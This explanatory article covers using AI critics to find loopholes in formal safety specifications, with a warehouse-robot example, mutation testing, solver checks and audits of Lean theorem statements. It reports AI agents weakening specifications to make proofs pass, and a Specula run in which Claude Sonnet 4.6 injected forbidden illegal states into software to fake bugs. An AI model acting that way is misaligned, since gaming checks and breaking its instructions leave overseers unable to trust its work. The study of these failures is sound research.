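# Using AI systems to critique and stress-test formal safety specifications

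## What is a loophole in a formal safety specification?

A formal specification states, in a language a machine can check, which behaviors a system may show. Engineers write specifications for robot controllers, medical devices, operating-system kernels and cryptographic software, and then try to prove that the system never shows any other behavior. Even if the proof is correct, the system can still hurt someone through a loophole, which is a behavior that the specification permits but the engineers never meant to permit.

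Human reviewers have done most of the searching for loopholes. Researchers have proposed giving part of this work to AI systems, and experiments now cover mathematical statements, software, driving rules and legal texts. An AI system that searches for flaws in a specification somebody else wrote is called a critic. Nobody can identify a loophole from the specification alone, because a loophole is a difference between what the specification says and what its writers wanted.

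### Two sets of behaviors

A behavior is one complete history of a system, covering where each part is and what it does at every moment. A specification divides all conceivable behaviors into permitted and forbidden ones, and the permitted ones form a set, S. The intent behind the specification is a second set, I, which contains the behaviors its authors would accept if asked about each one. S is defined in a file, and for most purposes a program can test whether a recorded behavior belongs to it. The set I exists only in people's heads and in informal documents, and authors often don't know whether they would accept a behavior until they see it.

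A loophole is a behavior that a specification allows but its designers did not intend to allow. A specification with a loophole is too permissive, while one that forbids a behavior they intended to allow is too strict. A single specification can easily be both.

The set B contains the behaviors that the actual system can produce. Verification checks that B lies inside S, and validation checks that S matches I. People near the machine care whether B lies inside I. Verification establishes this only when S has no loopholes, because B ⊆ S guarantees B ⊆ I only if S ⊆ I.

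A specification that is too strict doesn't break this chain of inference, and some researchers accept excess strictness on purpose. The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes "conservative" conditions that are sufficient but not necessary for safety, such as a requirement that an AI system have no incentive to influence the outside world. Excess strictness usually makes a system less useful, and it can also make the system less safe if it forbids behavior that would have prevented harm.

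### A warehouse robot

Suppose a warehouse robot has a wheeled base and an arm that lifts crates with a suction cup. Its safety rule is that the base must not move whenever a person is within 1 meter of it. Let d(t) be the distance in meters from the base to the nearest person at time t, and v(t) the speed of the base. Formally, the rule is that for every t, if d(t) ≤ 1, then v(t) = 0.

An engineer can prove that a controller obeys this rule, given some assumptions. Suppose the base starts at rest, drives at most 1.5 meters per second and brakes evenly to a stop in half a second. Suppose also that people walk at most 2 meters per second and the sensors detect everyone without delay. The controller brakes whenever anyone comes within 2.4 meters and releases the brake only when everyone is farther away. During the half second of braking, a person covers at most 1 meter and the base at most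 0.375 meters, so the gap shrinks by at most 1.375 meters and at least 1.025 meters remain. The base therefore stops before anyone is within 1 meter and stays still while anyone remains there. This argument covers all of the infinitely many paths people in the warehouse could take, and a proof checker could confirm each step.

Four behaviors show how the rule and the intent line up.

| What happens | The rule | The authors |
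|---|---|---|
| The base halts and a worker walks past at 0.8 meters | permits it | accept it |
| The base drives on while a worker stands 0.5 meters ahead | forbids it | reject it |
| The base stands still and the arm swings at full speed 0.6 meters from a worker's head | permits it | reject it |
| The base backs slowly away from a worker whom it is helping to trap | forbids it | accept it |

The third row is a loophole that the proof cannot expose, because the formula does not include the arm's speed. Every line of the proof holds whether the arm is resting or flailing.

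In the fourth row, the controller never drives into anyone, but a worker can still be trapped. Suppose a worker squeezes past the resting robot, a stack of pallets slips, and the worker is stuck between the pallets and the robot's base. Backing away would free the worker, but the rule forbids the robot to move because the distance is nearly zero. Here too the proof doesn't reveal the problem. It establishes that the base never moves when somebody is this close, and the locked wheels are consistent with that. The rule's strictness therefore creates a second loophole, because a history in which the robot holds the worker in place for ten minutes satisfies the rule, although no author would accept it.

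Patching the text only partly solves the problem. Suppose the rule is revised so that no part of the robot may move when a person is within 1 meter, unless the movement takes that part farther from every such person. This forbids the swinging arm and allows the robot to back away from the trapped worker. But the rule still allows a suction cup to drop a crate on someone's foot, because no part of the robot has to move to release it. It also still forbids the retreat if a colleague is kneeling behind the robot to help, because the base would move closer to that colleague.

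How much such gaps matter depends on the system choosing the behavior. A simple controller may never swing its arm near people, so the loophole stays unused. But a planning system that is rewarded for crates moved per hour and forbidden to drive near people gains by doing as much as possible there with its arm. Dalrymple and colleagues relate this problem to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. A proxy for "harm" can match human judgment well in normal situations but diverge from it when a system optimizes against the proxy. They conclude that a specification may need to be highly accurate when the system under it is good at optimizing or planning.

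### Cheap proofs and expensive specifications

For decades this problem stayed small because proofs were hard to produce. The best-known verified operating-system kernel, seL4, has about 8,700 lines of C code, and verifying it took specialists years. Few teams could take on a comparable project, and the ones that did put much of their effort into the specification.

AI has made one half of that work, writing the proofs, easier. In his December 2025 blog post *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann explains that language models can write proof scripts even though they make things up, because a proof checker rejects every invalid proof and the model has to try again. He argues that the checker is itself a small, verified piece of code, so it is almost impossible to get a bad proof past it. A theorem that passes the check therefore holds even if the prover is unreliable or hostile.

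A proof checker takes the statement of the theorem, including the specification, as given, so it won't catch a mistake there however many times the prover retries. As errors in the proofs disappear, those that remain are in the specification and the assumptions around it. In November 2026 Google DeepMind published proofs about the machine code of libsignal, the reference implementation of the Signal messaging protocol. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports about 6.5 million lines of proof in Lean, a programming language and proof checker. Those proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that a reader has to take on trust. Nobody needs to read the proofs, because Lean checks them, but somebody does need to read the 26,000 lines, which are too many to take in at one sitting.

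A few weeks earlier, on 22 October, Anthropic had published *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), which describes a still larger project. Anthropic and its partner Theorem report that the AI model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic opens by saying that the world needs ways to prove code free of bugs, but the properties Claude proved are narrower than that.

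The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for fuzz testing. A fuzz test is a small program that passes a block of bytes to a library and checks for failures. Normally a computer runs it on enormous numbers of generated blocks. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), an automatic step turned the existing fuzz tests into formal specifications, and Claude then proved that the specifications hold for all inputs up to a size limit, whereas fuzzing only samples them. The property, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), is that the compiled program, started from any of 239 entry points, exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. The proofs assume that the input is smaller than 64 megabytes and that the program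 runs in a modeled environment consisting of a RISC-V processor and Linux.

This is a valuable result, and in producing it Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. The specification was also a prudent choice. Hardly anyone wants a library to crash, so there is little dispute about intent, and the tests were written before the proofs, which gave the prover less opportunity to shape them to suit the proofs.

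Still, the specification permits a very wide range of behavior. An image decoder that returns the wrong picture satisfies it, unless the fuzz test contains an assertion about the picture. So does a signature checker that accepts forged signatures without crashing. The proofs don't cover functions that no fuzz test calls, or versions of the same libraries compiled for the processors in most laptops and phones. These gaps aren't errors in Anthropic's work, but a user who takes "formally verified" to mean "correct" is assuming a specification that nobody wrote. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026), the software researcher Alperen Keles similarly complains that people now mean many different things by "formally verified", and that verified systems still turn out to have bugs.

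OpenNET puts the proofs at about 180 million lines for the proof checker Rocq, while Keles speaks of a billion. The difference hardly affects trust in the result, since a machine checks the lines either way, but changing a word in the specification would affect it a great deal.

In *The proof is in the spec* (2026), Palina Tolmach and Natalie Klaus of the company Runtime Verification point out that a proof checker cannot establish whether the formal model accurately represents the implementation, or whether the specification describes what people actually want. Their company sells verification services, so it has an interest in the view that specifying is the hard part, but their examples are still persuasive.

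In one test, researchers asked Claude to describe how Etcd, a widely used database, implements a protocol called Raft. The model Claude returned was close to the textbook version of Raft from the original paper. It passed every check but had little to do with Etcd.

Tolmach and Klaus take an example of a flawed specification from FaithformBench, a 2026 paper by Cornish and colleagues. The researchers gave an AI translator a deliberately false claim, that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). The translator wrote the claim in Lean and declared x to be a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on). No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the premise is impossible, anything follows from it, and the false claim becomes a theorem. Logicians call such a statement vacuous, meaning that it holds for a trivial reason and establishes nothing about the original problem. Tolmach and Klaus add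 that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement instead of finding the bug. If the same system writes both the specification and the proof, that incentive affects the specification, which no checker examines.

Some failures occur in software that the specification assumes is correct. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports that fuzzing a verified implementation of zlib, a common compression format, revealed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code on which the program depends. The theorem about zlib remained true, but it did not cover the runtime. A reviewer who read only the theorem would have had no reason to look there, so an audit has to examine the assumptions as well as the formula.

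### The proposal to use AI as a critic

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* made an early suggestion that AI systems might do some of this auditing. It argues that AI systems should have quantitative safety guarantees, built from three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, as the walking speeds and braking times do on a small scale in the warehouse example. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate, which is a proof that a small trusted program can check without trusting whoever produced it, or, failing that, a weaker bound on the risk.

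*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* largely concedes that nobody knows how to write a specification for anything as open-ended as "do no harm". It ranks specifications on eight levels, the highest of which would encode everything humans might want. But it argues that most other approaches to AI safety also need some formal statement of what a system should do. It also argues that progress in AI should make specifications easier to write, since AI systems could suggest new ones, critique proposed ones, and generate cases in which two candidates differ.

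The last of these tasks is the most concrete. An AI system receives the original robot rule and the patched one and looks for a behavior that one permits and the other forbids, such as the swinging arm. A warehouse manager can then judge which rule is right about that behavior without reading either formula. However, this comparison exposes only flaws that the rules don't share. Both permit the falling crate, so the comparison won't reveal that flaw.

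Dalrymple and colleagues describe the idea in one sentence and offer no method or experiment. They do not say where the second candidate should come from, and two drafts by the same model could well share omissions. They also leave open what form a critique should take. A critic might return a counterexample, meaning a concrete behavior that exhibits the flaw and that a program can run through a checker, or it might return a paragraph of misgivings. This gap is awkward for a scheme whose appeal is that no one has to trust a powerful AI system's word, because a critic's report that it found nothing wrong does not come with a certificate, as a proof does.

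The same year, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched a funding programme along these lines. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's founding thesis, describes a workflow in which AI models talk with experts, read scientific papers and analyze data, then propose changes to the world model and the specification. Humans audit every change, much as programmers review one another's code. Other models then search for a proof that an autonomous system meets the specification, and a verified checker examines the proof certificate before anyone deploys the system.

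Dalrymple's sample specification shows that even a one-line formula can have loopholes that take auditors some thought to spot. It allows at most a 1 in 10,000 probability that someone comes to harm with the AI system in control who, in the same circumstances, would have come to no harm had the system done nothing. This comparison avoids blaming the system for accidents that would have happened anyway. But if "harm" is a yes-or-no matter, the specification doesn't count the death of a patient who would have had only a rash without the system, because the patient comes to harm in both cases. It also doesn't count the harm to a worker stuck against a warehouse robot when the controller decides to keep the robot still, because the worker would also come to harm if the system did nothing. Dalrymple offers the formula only to illustrate the language, and a real specification would grade harms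 by severity.

Dalrymple foresees a professional-grade interface that would let auditors review proven guarantees and sample trajectories, try to break the system, and write new safety specifications when the old ones fall short. ARIA's page about the programme mentions AI assistants that help to review specifications. The thesis also briefly hints at AI systems reviewing one another, since it says that the models that draft world models should hold structured discussions about the components with humans "or potentially with each other". Dalrymple leaves the teams that ARIA funds to work out how a reviewer, human or machine, would find a loophole, and none of the three open questions Dalrymple lists concerns this. A sample trajectory helps only if it shows the loophole, and random samples of the robot's working day might contain thousands of uneventful trips and no slipping pallets.

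By the second version of the thesis, in May 2026, proofs had become easy to produce and the emphasis had moved to auditing, which is now a named aim. ARIA had by then shifted £18 million from fine-tuning models to building tools. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann, the programme director, observes that as verification scales up, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The tools should help people build justified confidence in specifications by revealing edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. The warehouse example contains all three: the trapped worker is an edge case, the swinging arm is a counterexample, and the hidden assumption is that the sensors see everyone without delay.

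This request is clearer than the one from 2024, and it leaves the judgment to people, who are the only authority on what they meant. But Ammann names no technique for finding the cases and no measure of how many a tool has missed. She hopes that a small human team will be able to audit the work of a much larger fleet of AI agents, so human attention will be scarce. If a tool finds ten thousand edge cases and the auditor has time for twenty, the tool has to select which ones to show. The thesis includes no rule for selecting them and no test of when the auditor's confidence is justified.

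## How does an AI system search a specification for flaws?

Several techniques, most of them from software verification and testing, can reveal the edge cases that Ammann asks for. In nearly all of these techniques, a language model or an older search program proposes a concrete behavior, and a checker determines mechanically whether the specification permits it.

The warehouse rule (if d(t) ≤ 1, then v(t) = 0) is small enough to try each method on.

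### Mechanical screens

The checks that take the least work don't require knowing what the specification's writers intended. They use a solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of formulas or proves that none exist.

A critic can ask the solver for any history that satisfies the specification. For the robot rule, the solver immediately returns one in which the base never moves. Now suppose the warehouse adds a fire rule, under which the base must leave its aisle within 10 seconds of an alarm. The two rules together are still satisfiable, because in most histories no alarm sounds. To expose the contradiction, the critic has to think of a situation in which the rules conflict and ask the solver for a history that contains it. Here, an alarm sounds while someone stands right beside the base for the next 10 seconds, and the solver finds no permitted history that fits.

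A different query checks for vacuity by having the solver search for a reachable state where d(t) ≤ 1. The rule constrains the base only in such states, so it is vacuous if there are none. Suppose a programmer measures d from the center of the base, which extends 1.1 meters from its center on every side. Nobody standing on the floor can then be "within 1 meter", so the solver finds no such state, and every controller satisfies the rule, including one that drives into people at full speed. Some provers for mathematics run a related check by trying to disprove a statement as well as prove it.

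Software that generates specifications produces many vacuous ones. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,936 specifications of Java methods that had been accepted by a verifier, a program that tries to prove automatically that code meets its specification. Most came from six language models and some from two older tools. One of those tools, Houdini, fills in templates and deletes whatever the verifier refutes. But a verifier never refutes a precondition (an assumption about the input), so Houdini keeps preconditions that contradict each other. In 90.7% of Houdini's accepted specifications that had a postcondition (a statement of what must hold when the method returns), the precondition ruled out every valid input. Houdini still had the highest acceptance rate of all the tools and models.

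A proof can also be valid and have nothing to do with the specification. The robot's files might contain the distance rule while the theorem says only that the controller's main loop never crashes. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, separate three "surfaces" on which verified code can fail:

- On surface A, the verifier rejects the proof.
- On surface B, the verifier accepts the proof, but the proven statement doesn't refer to the specification.
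- On surface C, the statement refers to the specification, but the specification doesn't capture what the user asked for.

To measure the gap between A and B, they reran a published pipeline in which a language model, here Claude Opus 4.7, writes programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 small programming problems, the verifier accepted 99.1% of 1,640 samples. Only 1.9% of the accepted samples had a postcondition that referred to anything defined in the specification, compared with 2.7% and 2.3% on two other benchmarks. The main reason is that 94.7% of the accepted HumanEval samples had no postcondition at all. The worked example in the prompt had none either, and the model probably imitated it.

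Vempaty and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean 98% of the specifications were vacuous. Their screen rejects a postcondition written directly into the program, such as "the result is twice the input", even though it constrains the result, and it accepts a named condition that is always true.

They also built a pipeline that enforces the screen, so that every proof refers to its specification. On one benchmark, 124 of 1,080 fully verified Rust programs (11.48%) still failed hidden tests, and on another, 229 of 1,545 did (14.82%). A faulty translation into Rust or a wrong test could explain some of these failures, and the totals don't show how many come from weak specifications. In the paper's example of a weak specification, the task is to return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result not be negative, so a program that returns 0 for the list 5,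 3, 7 passes verification.

The swinging arm also passes all of these checks, because the robot rule is satisfiable, people do come within 1 meter, and the proof is about the rule.

### Scenarios with labels

To find a flaw in a specification, a critic needs some evidence of what the specification was meant to require, and the informal requirement is usually the best source available. A language model uses it to write examples of concrete behaviors and labels each one "accept" or "reject" according to what the authors presumably want. A checker then evaluates the formula on each behavior. The specification may be too permissive if the formula permits a behavior labeled "reject", or too strict if it forbids one labeled "accept".

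Suppose the informal requirement says that the robot must not injure people who work near it. The critic might describe a case where the base is at rest, a worker stands 0.6 meters away, and the arm sweeps toward the worker's head at 2 meters per second, and label it "reject". The rule permits this, which reveals the loophole. The critic could also show that the rule is too strict by labeling the slow retreat from a trapped worker "accept", since the rule forbids it.

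The rule has two variables, d and v, so a critic that must describe behaviors using only those variables can't mention the arm. It would describe the arm's dangerous sweep as "d = 0.6, v = 0", which looks harmless. The scenarios therefore need someone to supply a more detailed description of the warehouse than the specification contains.

Cunha and Macedo (2025), in *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, tested how well language models write such scenarios. They used Alloy, a specification language that describes a domain as sets and relations and has a tool that can check any concrete example. They took 43 requirements from four teaching exercises, along with thousands of wrong formalizations that students had submitted over the years. For the requirement "Only students can be enrolled in courses", the most common wrong answer forbids professors to enroll. That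 is too permissive, because a person who is neither a student nor a professor can enroll, and too strict, because a professor in this exercise can also be a student.

GPT-5 (August 2025 version) wrote three positive and three negative examples per requirement. Of the 258 examples, 247 (96%) were valid, meaning well formed and consistent with a hidden reference specification. The whole set cost $3.56. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 81%, Claude Opus 4.1 scored above 75%, and the cheaper GPT-5 Mini reached 67%. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, produced only a handful of examples that Alloy could read. When the prompt contained no sample test cases, GPT-5 fell to 46%, mostly because of syntax errors.

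Cunha and Macedo then ran the examples against the students' wrong specifications. With one positive and one negative example per requirement, the examples missed an average of 38.1% of the wrong specifications. With five of each, the average was 6.43%, although the examples caught every wrong specification for only 5 of the 35 requirements in that run. These are good results for a model that is now more than a year old, but they somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the averages include only requirements for which all the examples were valid. Cunha and Macedo needed the reference specification to know which those were, and an author who is still writing the specification has no such reference.

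Across three runs, 14 examples were invalid because they disagreed with the reference, and 9 of these concerned the requirement "A professor cannot teach colleagues". GPT-5 took "colleagues" to mean all other professors, as many students had, while the reference meant professors who teach a course together. A wrong label like this makes a good specification look flawed and can hide the flaw in a bad one. The labels are the critic's guesses about intent, so a person has to confirm them, especially when the requirement is ambiguous.

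### Mutants

A critic can start from a working system and create broken versions of it, instead of inventing behaviors from a text. A good specification should reject most of these versions, and any it still accepts show where it is too permissive.

The warehouse controller brakes when anyone comes within 2.4 meters. A mutant that brakes at 1.2 meters instead can still be rolling when a person is less than 1 meter away, so the rule rejects it. Another mutant lacks the line that slows the arm near people. It survives because the rule doesn't require the arm to slow down, and this exposes the loophole. A mutant with a dimmer status light also survives, but that change doesn't matter. Survival therefore shows only that the specification leaves something open, which may be deliberate.

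A variant of the method alters outputs rather than programs. In *Intent Formalization* (2026), Lahiri describes two measures based on it. Let T be a set of recorded pairs (i, o), where o is the correct output for input i, and let o′ be an altered version of o.

- The share of pairs (i, o) that the specification accepts should be 1. A lower value means that it is too strict.
- The share of altered pairs (i, o′) that it rejects should be high. A low value means that it is too permissive.

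The second share needn't reach 1, because some tasks have several correct outputs, and an alteration may produce another of them. Lahiri calls the two properties soundness and completeness, and adds that the alterations should resemble mistakes that people and AI systems make.

These simple measures can find flaws that expert reviewers miss. In one case, GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the common elements of two lists. The specification required every element of the result to occur in both lists, with no duplicates, and expert reviewers rated it "strong". But an empty list satisfies it for any inputs, a flaw that an automated check with altered outputs found.

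Lahiri is also a co-author of *Spec-Harness*, which extends the idea to preconditions. It replaces the body of a Java method with a stub that fixes one input and one output, and has a verifier try to prove that the specification accepts the pair and, separately, that it rejects it. If neither proof succeeds, the pair doesn't count. Four scores result, and each points to a particular repair:

| What the tool checks | What a low score means |
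|---|---|
| The postcondition accepts right outputs | It is wrong or too strict |
| The postcondition rejects altered outputs | It is too permissive |
| The precondition admits valid inputs | It excludes cases the method handles |
| The precondition rejects inputs on which the method fails | It lets bad inputs through |

One example in the paper is a method that swaps the case of a letter and leaves other characters unchanged. A language model wrote a specification for it that lets a lowercase letter become any capital letter, so "a" may become "Q", and that has a precondition excluding characters such as "+". The verifier accepted the specification without indicating that the postcondition needs to be tightened and the precondition loosened.

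Of the 14,936 accepted specifications, 22.7% had no postcondition. In another group, the model had changed the accompanying code. The researchers counted a specification as adequate if its postcondition accepted the right outputs and rejected the altered ones in at least three quarters of the decided checks. 35.6% met this standard.

Misu and colleagues also gave the scores to coding agents as feedback and evaluated the results on tests the agents never saw. The share of tasks for which Codex wrote an adequate, verified specification rose from 60% to 75% on one benchmark and from 25% to 41% on another. Claude Code improved by 10 and 5 points, but the 5-point gain was not statistically significant. The share of its specifications that passed the verifier also fell, from 86% to 74% on the easier benchmark, because stronger claims are harder to prove.

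The scores are only a rough guide to quality. When two doctoral students judged 100 specifications by hand, the threshold matched their verdict on 67. The tool also runs the reference program and treats its outputs as correct, so if that program has a bug, a specification that correctly forbids the buggy behavior loses points.

*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used mutants to test whether specifications were too permissive. Six language models wrote specifications for the HumanEval problems in the proof checker Rocq. For each specification, a language model first had to prove that it accepts the right outputs, about 756 per problem. The researchers then introduced bugs into the Python solutions, for instance by swapping plus and minus, and collected 10 wrong outputs per problem. A proof that the specification accepts any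 of these wrong outputs shows that it is too permissive.

The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, produced specifications that passed every test for 28.05% of the problems, and the weakest did so for 1.22%. But for all six models, every specification that passed the tests with correct outputs also passed the tests with wrong ones, so the mutants eliminated none.

Yang and colleagues conclude that specifications which accept hundreds of correct outputs are usually precise, at least for simple programs. That may be so, but their test was lenient. The prover first predicted whether a specification accepted a wrong output, and attempted a proof only if it predicted that it did. A failed proof is also weak evidence that a specification rejects an output, because the same prover could prove all the correct outputs for only 30.49% of the specifications that human experts had written and reviewed.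 The contrast with *Spec-Harness* is probably also due partly to how specifications were selected. *Spec-Harness* counted specifications that a verifier had accepted, and an empty specification passes a verifier easily.

### Comparing two specifications

A solver can carry out the comparison that Dalrymple and colleagues suggested. Given two versions of the robot rule, R₁ and R₂, the critic queries the solver for a history h that one version permits and the other forbids.

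Let R₁ be the original rule and R₂ the patched one. The solver might return a history in which an arm swings 0.60 meters from a worker, which only R₁ permits. If the critic repeats the query, the solver might return the same arm at 0.61 meters. To find other kinds of difference, the critic must generalize from these examples, exclude all histories in which only the arm approaches someone, and query again. The solver must then return a different kind of history, such as one in which the base backs away from the trapped worker, which only R₂ permits. When the solver reports that no differences remain, the two rules agree on every history the critic has not excluded.

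Some evidence suggests that people are good at judging single cases found in this way. Lahiri reports on TiCoder, a system that applies the same idea to programs. A language model writes several candidate programs for a request, and the system looks for inputs on which their outputs differ. For "Find the shared elements from two lists", it might ask whether the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should give 2, 2. A user who answers no has decided that duplicates don't count. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder.

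When comparing two specifications, it's safer to search for a difference than to try to prove them equivalent. A concrete history that one permits and the other forbids shows that they differ, whereas a failed proof may only mean that the prover failed. Yang and colleagues had 29 problems for which both a human and a model had written a specification that passed their tests. They could prove the two equivalent in 9 cases. In 3 more they proved only one direction, but manual inspection showed that these pairs were also equivalent. For the other 17 pairs, the lack of a proof leaves it unclear whether the specifications differ.

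A second version can come from an earlier draft, another engineer, or a model that formalizes the same text independently. Comparing the two versions does not reveal flaws that both contain, such as the falling crate here.

### Checking against code and tests

In verified software, different teams often derive the program, the specification and the test suite from the same requirements. Ji and Xu, in *Finding Specification Blind Spots via Fuzz Testing*, use the tests to decide whether a gap in the specification is deliberate. Their tool, FAST, which uses no language model, makes small changes to the code, tries to verify each mutant against the unchanged specification, and runs the tests on it.

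| Verification of the mutant | Tests | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| succeeds | fail | The specification omits something the tests require, so there is probably a loophole |
| succeeds | pass, and they exercise the changed code | The gap is probably intended |
| succeeds | pass, but they never exercise the changed code | Undecided, so a person must look |
| fails | pass | The tests may have a gap |
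| fails | fail | Both notice the change |

Suppose the arm's engineers have a test that places a dummy 0.6 meters away and requires the arm to stay slow. FAST deletes the line that slows the arm. The proof about the base still succeeds but the dummy test fails, so the tool reports a likely loophole without human judgment. If nobody has written a test about dropping crates, a mutant that releases the suction cup near people is among the undecided cases.

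When a mutant fails verification but passes the tests, the fault may lie in an overly strict specification rather than in the tests. For example, a mutant that backs away from a trapped worker would fail verification because the rule forbids the movement, but it would pass the tests because they allow it.

Ji and Xu tried FAST on two mature projects. The Diem Payment Network, a set of programs for a digital currency, had 404 places where the tool could change the code. Sixteen mutants survived verification, and 13 of them exposed real omissions in the specification, which the developers fixed. In one of those 13, FAST had changed a 1 to a 0 in the line that raises an account's sequence number after each transaction. The changed code passed verification even though it would let an attacker resubmit an old payment. A unit test caught the change, and the developers repaired the specification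 by adding one postcondition.

The other project was s2n, Amazon's implementation of the TLS protocol for encrypted connections. It had 6,772 places to change, too many to try in every combination, so FAST prioritized further changes to mutants that triggered fewer verification errors than their predecessors. In 72 hours it found 348 survivors. Ji and Xu examined 22, mainly ones that had failed tests, and confirmed 21 omissions. Because they picked the most promising survivors, this result can't be used to estimate how many of the 348 are flaws, but starting with survivors that failed tests is a workable rule for an auditor with limited time.

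FAST assumes that the three teams made different mistakes. That assumption is much weaker if one model writes the code, the specification and the tests. FAST also misses a loophole when a mutant's proof fails only because the hints that guide the verifier are out of date. A language model could help by writing mutants that resemble plausible errors, which simple operator swaps rarely do. Yang and colleagues included such mutants in their study.

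### The combined loop

The five methods fit together, since each produces behaviors on which somebody can rule.

```
input: informal text D, specification S,
       code C and tests T if they exist

if S is contradictory or vacuous, or the proof omits S:
    report this and stop

S2 = second specification, written from D without seeing S
cases = scenarios written from D, labeled accept or reject
      + wrong behaviors of mutants of C, labeled reject
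      + behaviors on which S and S2 differ, unlabeled
      + behaviors of mutants that pass S and fail T,
        labeled reject

run every case through S
keep cases with no label or with a label S contradicts
group similar cases and rank the groups

for one case from each group, best first:
    ask the authors: would you accept this?
    if their answer contradicts S:
        revise S and add the case to the permanent tests

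repeat until the budget is spent
```

None of the experiments above covers the whole loop. The specification's authors take part at only one point, where they rule on single cases, but everything else depends on those rulings because the labels are provisional until somebody confirms them. People also have to decide what the description of the world includes. If it leaves out crates, no scenario, mutant or solver query will include a dropped crate.

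Having an AI model carry out the line "revise S" is risky because of the incentive to weaken specifications, which Tolmach and Klaus point out. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of coding agents with several guards against such weakening. The agents write specifications of concurrent and distributed software in the language TLA+. Each specification consists of a model of what the software does and a list of invariants, properties that must hold in every reachable state.

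Specula records real executions of the software and requires the model to permit all of them, which catches models that are too strict. But an agent can meet this requirement by making the model permit nearly anything. While modeling the storage system Kudu, for example, an agent changed the model so that a server always overwrites the end of its log with whatever arrives. The model then permitted the recorded executions, but it also allowed a delayed message to delete entries that the system had already committed. Specula therefore also explores the states of every repaired model and checks them against the invariants, which showed that this repair was too permissive.

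An agent might weaken the invariants instead, so it has to cite evidence for each one from the code, its history or its developers' discussions. Some weak invariants are right. For example, MongoDB can report an entry as committed before the entry is on disk, and the revision history shows that its developers chose this for speed, so the textbook invariant would have been too strict. When the model violates an invariant, an agent must reproduce the problem in the running software before the violation counts as a bug.

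Cheng and colleagues ran Specula on 48 systems and found 249 bugs. The agents had to repair their models for all 48 systems and revise invariants for 36. With Claude Opus 4.8, the researchers saw no cheating at the reproduction stage. With the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6, 39 false bugs reached that stage in a test on five systems. Sonnet dropped 33 after failing to reproduce them. For the other 6, it injected illegal states into the running software to make the bug appear, although its instructions forbade this.

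Cheng and colleagues do not guarantee that the invariants include every property the software should have. In the warehouse, Specula's guards would probably stop an agent from loosening the robot's model so far that it allowed the base to roll past people, but they would do nothing about the arm until somebody wrote an invariant that mentions it.

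## What do AI audits find in formal statements written by experts?

A critic of a formal theorem usually has a published paper to read and can sometimes question the people who wrote it, whereas a critic of the warehouse rule has to guess much of what the warehouse's operators want, because nobody has written it all down.

Mathematicians now write many theorems and conjectures in Lean without a proof, as targets for AI provers. Each statement specifies what counts as a solution, because Lean accepts any proof of the statement as written and nothing else. If the statement claims less than the theorem, it is too permissive, and Lean will accept proofs that don't establish the theorem. If it is false as written, it is too strict, because even someone with a correct proof of the intended theorem can't prove it. Both are misformalizations, which are formal statements whose meaning differs from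 that of their informal source.

Misformalizations are often easy to expose. When a prover settles a famous conjecture in a dozen lines, or disproves a theorem published years ago, the most likely explanation is an error in the formal statement. Lean checks the proof, so a person only has to work out where the statement differs from the source. Many of the people who write these statements know both the mathematics and Lean, so their work is a fair test of whether AI critics find errors that careful experts miss.

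### Fifty theorems from the *Annals of Mathematics*

The fullest account of such an audit is *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, October 2026). It describes AnnalsChallenge, a set of 50 Lean statements. Each states the main result of a paper that the *Annals*, one of the top journals in pure mathematics, published between 2020 and mid-2026.

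The team wrote the statements by hand over ten months, starting with the easiest. They had first rated all 207 papers from the period on a scale from 1 to 5, by how hard the main theorem would be to state with Lean's existing library. The final set has 36 statements of difficulty 1, 11 of difficulty 2 and 3 of difficulty 3. It therefore favors theorems whose terms the library already defines. Statements that need many new definitions could well contain more errors.

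After writing each statement, the team reviewed it in depth for wrong edge cases, missing hypotheses, misreadings and other differences from the paper. The reviewers included mathematicians from a range of fields who had worked with Lean. AI models audited the statements only after all 50 had passed this review.

Claude Fable 5 checked each file first, followed by GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra and then Claude Fable 5 again. In each pass, the model was given the paper and the Lean file and asked to look for subtle errors in the statement and its underlying definitions. The prompt suggested testing definitions on special cases. It told the model not to attempt the theorem itself, which would be a major project, but said an unexpectedly simple proof or disproof would be welcome as a sign of a misformalization. People then reviewed the models' findings.

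| Outcome of the three passes | Papers |
|---|---|
| No issue of mathematical significance | 32 |
| An assumption missing from the published paper | 7 |
| A mistake in the formalization | 11 |

After experts had written and reviewed the statements, 22% were still wrong. Browning and colleagues fixed all 11 before releasing the set. They list each gap in the *Annals* papers but do not describe their own mistakes, so a reader cannot judge how serious those were.

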